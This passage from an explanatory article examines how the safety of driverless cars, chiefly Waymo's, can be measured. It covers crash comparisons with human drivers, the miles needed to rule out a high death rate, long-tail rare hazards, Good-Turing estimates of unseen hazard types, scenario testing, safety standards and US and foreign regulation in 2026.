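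The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. Its researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate for Waymo 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, with 81% fewer injury crashes.

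The two analyses agree less well on individual cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, its best result among the three cities where it has driven most. IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, compared with 71% in Los Angeles and 76% in Phoenix. The analyses cover different periods and types of crash, so both figures could be right, but any single percentage for how much safer the cars are than human drivers depends heavily on which crashes it includes.

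Neither analysis covers freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both analyses therefore leave out the times Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison of injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless cars in reported crashes had nobody inside. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes it compared and in 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, which closes about two-fifths of the gap. These are shares of crashes, not rates per mile, so they can't simply be subtracted from Waymo's 82% reduction. Waymo also replies, with good reason, that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

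Safety comparisons also depend on which human drivers are used. Impact NYC, a New York group, concluded that Waymo's cars had a higher rate of serious crashes than the city's taxis and other for-hire vehicles, but Miller (2026) rejects this finding. Waymo says no public data would allow a sound comparison with professional drivers. Its own crash and mileage data are public, so anyone can redo the calculations. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* reports that a journalist who follows the industry could think of nothing obvious missing from those data.

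Outsiders cannot do this for other companies. These companies have to report crashes but not miles, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains, so their crash rates are unknown.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is strong, even allowing generously for these objections, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker.

### How many miles without a death?

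Waymo publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful one. The formula from the DARPA races shows how many it would take. If an event happens at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*). Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without the event. A rate that would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time is hard to believe, so the highest believable rate satisfies

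e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, or λ*n* = ln 20 ≈ 3.

With 95% confidence, then, the rate is at most 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The United States had 1.19 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to a NHTSA figure that Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* quotes. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives about 252 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive with no deaths, including in crashes that somebody else caused, to show that it was no worse than average. A single death would raise the requirement to about 400 million miles. To show that its rate was 80% lower, the fleet would have to drive 1.26 billion miles without a death.

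Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes far less driving to show how a car's injury rate compares with that of human drivers. RAND, a research organisation, put the human rate in 2013 at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. A fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which is about a week of Waymo's driving in early 2026.

The national death rate is also a rough comparison for a new car on city streets, because it includes old cars and rural roads. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses New York's taxis instead. These drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes in 2015 that killed or seriously injured someone, or one such crash per 134 million miles. A test three times that long would cover about 400 million miles.

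All these calculations assume that the fleet's driving software never changes. Philip Koopman, the safety expert who commented on the San Francisco power cut, writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that every software update "potentially invalidates previous experience". If Waymo replaced its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Even if no events occurred in that month, the data would only show that the rate was below one event per 6 million miles. For deaths, that limit would need to be 14 times lower.

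That is too strict as a general rule, since most updates change little about how the car drives, and the miles driven before them still provide some evidence. But the objection is real, since Waymo's school bus error came with an update.

### Why a good average can hide odd failures

People crash mostly in ordinary traffic, often because they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. A self-driving car has none of these problems, so it can prevent many crashes even if it handles unusual hazards worse than people do.

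Suppose Waymo's software had a new fault that injured someone once every 20 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, the fault would injure about ten people a year. But Waymo's overall injury rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, and its advantage over human drivers would fall only from 82% to 81%.

Injury rates leave out many failures. Waymo recorded only 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 72, which suggests that its cars seldom hit fixed objects hard. But the collisions with gates and chains that led to its 2025 recall hurt nobody, so they don't count towards an injury rate. Neither does driving through a closed lane that happens to be empty.

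Waymo argues that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars couldn't handle the difficult situations people face. This is convincing for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car, which a fleet of this size meets regularly. It is less convincing for a flooded road, because the cars meet so few of them that handling them well or badly has very little effect on the average crash rate.

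In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls groups of incidents that share a cause or a kind of victim "risk hot spots". He imagines a country, though he doesn't expect one like it, where every car is automated and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the dead are children on marked crossings outside schools. Few people would accept this, even though it saves 30,000 lives a year. Koopman argues that a lower average should be one requirement among several, alongside limits on particular dangers. One can agree and still give the average the most weight, since it counts the people who would otherwise have been hurt.

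### The long tail

Koopman's best-known argument is that a company that tries to find and fix each odd failure may never finish, however many miles its cars drive.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and engineers test it for a billion miles. In the first world there are 100 kinds of surprise, and the car meets each about ten times during the test. With luck, the engineers fix them all. In the second there are 100,000 kinds, and the car meets each once every 100 billion miles. It still meets about 1,000 surprises during the test, but nearly all are different, and they cover only 1% of the kinds that exist. After the engineers fix all of these, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

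A case between these two is easier to compare with a real fleet. Say there are 10,000 kinds of hazard, and a car meets each once per billion miles. Together they produce

10,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 encounter per 100,000 miles.

If engineers completely fix one kind of hazard, 9,999 remain, and the interval between encounters grows to 100,010 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week has 40 encounters in that time, nearly all with hazards it has not encountered before.

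A big fleet would still make some progress. In a year it would drive 208 million miles and meet about 1,880 of the 10,000 kinds, and fixing them all would cut the rate by 19%. If it drove that far every year, about 65% of the kinds would be gone after five years. In Koopman's second world, the same five years would remove only 1%. So whether fixing failures one by one can work depends on how long the tail is, which his argument doesn't establish.

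The calculations also oversimplify by treating every kind of hazard as separate and every encounter as a failure. A car that brakes for any solid object in its lane can cope with a ladder even if it has never encountered one, and training on ladders may help it with scaffolding poles.

Koopman's more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, offers two replies. The first is that many rare hazards are new combinations of familiar things. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed post and then go, even if someone is leaning on the post. If a road worker is holding the post, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A network may have learned about people, posts and stop signs without learning this difference. The second is that retraining sometimes fails to correct even a known fault. Koopman cites an Austin school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's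 cars handle school buses. He suspects that end-to-end training makes unwanted behaviour harder to remove, but calls this speculation.

He expects that getting cars to handle enough rare situations is "easily a decade away", if anyone can do it at all, and that robotaxis will need remote human help until then.

### Estimating what nobody has met yet

A company with good logs could learn something about the rare hazards its cars face by using a method from Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. The method needs only a count of how often each kind of event has occurred.

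Suppose a fleet has logged *N* unusual hazards, and *N*₁ of the kinds appear exactly once. Take any one event out of the log and ask whether it would have been new to the rest. It would have been only if it was the sole example of its kind. That is true of *N*₁ events out of *N*, so the chance that the next event is of a kind nobody has logged is about

*N*₁ / *N*.

In the example with 10,000 kinds, a year of driving produces about 2,080 events, and about 1,690 kinds appear only once. The estimate is therefore that 1,690/2,080, or 81%, of next year's hazards would be of a new kind, which is correct for that example. In Koopman's short-tailed world, almost no kind would appear just once in a billion miles, so the estimate would be close to zero. A fleet's operator can therefore use the log to tell which of these worlds the fleet is driving in.

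This gives the share of future *events* that will be new. Estimating how many *kinds* remain unseen also requires *N*₂, the number of kinds seen exactly twice. The estimate is *N*₁²/(2*N*₂), which ecologists use to work out how many species a survey has missed. With about 176 kinds seen twice, this gives roughly 8,100 unseen kinds, or 81% of the total. The two shares match here only because every kind is equally common. When some are much rarer than others, as on real roads, the second formula gives a minimum for the number of unseen kinds.

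The method has three weaknesses. Somebody must decide whether a ladder and a stepladder are one kind of hazard or two, and finer categories always make the tail look longer. Repeated failures at a single closure would also distort the count. Most seriously, the log may omit hazards that the software never noticed, so the count is likely to understate the risk from the hazards that matter most.

It would still be more informative than adding another hundred million miles to the total. Waymo's public files list crashes and miles but not the hazards its cars have encountered, so nobody outside the company can do the calculation.

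### Scenario tests and simulation

Testers can stage a hazard instead of waiting for one to turn up on the road. Urmson and colleagues wrote a playbook for Boss with more than 250 situations, from stopping at a stop sign to getting through a jammed junction. Each entry had a priority and described what Boss should do. The team usually ran tests from the playbook once a week, and daily before important events.

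The playbook was good at catching new software that broke existing functions, but less useful for finding faults nobody had thought of. The team found one such fault by letting Boss drive for the full length of the race, at least six hours or 60 miles. A 2-millimetre gash in a wire, which no list of traffic situations would have included, cut the car's electrical power.

Passing all 250 tests would not have shown how often Boss failed in general. If the situations tested were a random sample of those Boss would meet, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than 3/250, or 1.2%. But the team chose the situations itself and improved the software until Boss passed. Urmson and colleagues warn that it is too easy to "teach to the test". They therefore let human drivers approach Boss however they liked, but it still got stuck behind dust in qualifying.

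An outside examiner who kept the test situations secret would reduce the problem, but would still have to think of those situations. The organisers of SegmentMeIfYouCan do something similar by withholding the correct labels.

Koopman makes the same complaint about test tracks and simulation, which only test "things you have thought of". Simulation does have the great advantage of letting engineers study fatal crashes without anyone dying. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, because the cars have not driven enough miles to measure their death rate on the road. But the scenes all came from crashes by human drivers, so they hardly test mistakes that people seldom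 make, such as driving on after losing sight of a police officer.

Some companies use software to find difficult cases. Kodiak, which develops driverless lorries, uses an AI tool to search for situations that could lead to a collision. It is harder to tune a car to pass this kind of test than a fixed list of tests, but the search can only find situations the tool can represent. Generated scenes have the same limit in testing as in training.

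Perception is the hardest part of the driving software to check by any of these methods. In his 2018 talk, Koopman proposed ways to validate other parts. Conventional testing would cover the controls, and a simple, separate program could veto unsafe paths. But he put only question marks beside machine-learned perception.

### What the safety standards ask for

Older car-safety standards deal mainly with things that break. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers danger that arises even when a system works as designed, such as when a lidar's pulses miss a chain by passing above and below it. The standard divides situations into four groups, according to whether they are safe or hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to shrink both hazardous groups.

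For known hazards, the developer changes the design and tests it. For unknown ones, the developer has to search for them and then argue that few enough remain, which again depends on how long the tail of rare hazards is. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises industry standards for concentrating on specific, identified hazards and for relying on assumptions that date from cars with a human driver.

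UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, requires a developer to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. Independent assessors examine the safety case. The standard doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a pass mark. The developer has to explain how its cars will cope with surprises and what it will do when events on the road contradict the argument.

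A safety case suits rare hazards better than a fixed test does, because an assessor can ask why the developer believes its list of hazards is complete, but it also leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. Waymo prepares a safety case before it releases a new configuration, and its cars have still driven into floodwater and into closed lanes. A safety case is most useful if the company has to revise the claims that such incidents disprove.

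### What regulators require in 2026

The United States has no federal test of whether a driverless car is ready for unusual hazards. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal equipment standards, and NHTSA's recent proposals mostly adapt those standards to cars without a driver. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would exempt automated vehicles from certain rules on gear selectors. Another proposal would update the brake rules but keep the same stopping distances for every car, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Neither proposal covers how the software responds to a row of cones.

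In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary scheme that was closer to a safety case. *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* describes how companies would have submitted independent assessments of their safety processes. The agency has since withdrawn the proposal.

Crash reporting remains compulsory under a 2021 order. NHTSA has trimmed the order, and Sidley, another law firm, notes a planned rule that would make most of it permanent. IIHS wants the agency to require mileage reporting as well. An industry association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation in Congress had stalled as of July 2026.

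States can go further. California requires permits and can restrict them. In November it barred Waymo from freeways, but only after repeated failures on the road.

Other countries are moving towards approval in advance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. A draft United Nations regulation, which PolicyRisk (2026) summarises, would require an automated system to be able to perform the whole driving task. It was due for endorsement in spring 2026, and the United States would still have to adopt it separately.

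The American reporting order has a gap for rare hazards, because an operator has no crash to report when its car drives through a closed lane and hits nothing. The public learned of the 24 closed-lane entries of 2026 mainly through Waymo's recall filings, after the company had decided that they amounted to a defect.
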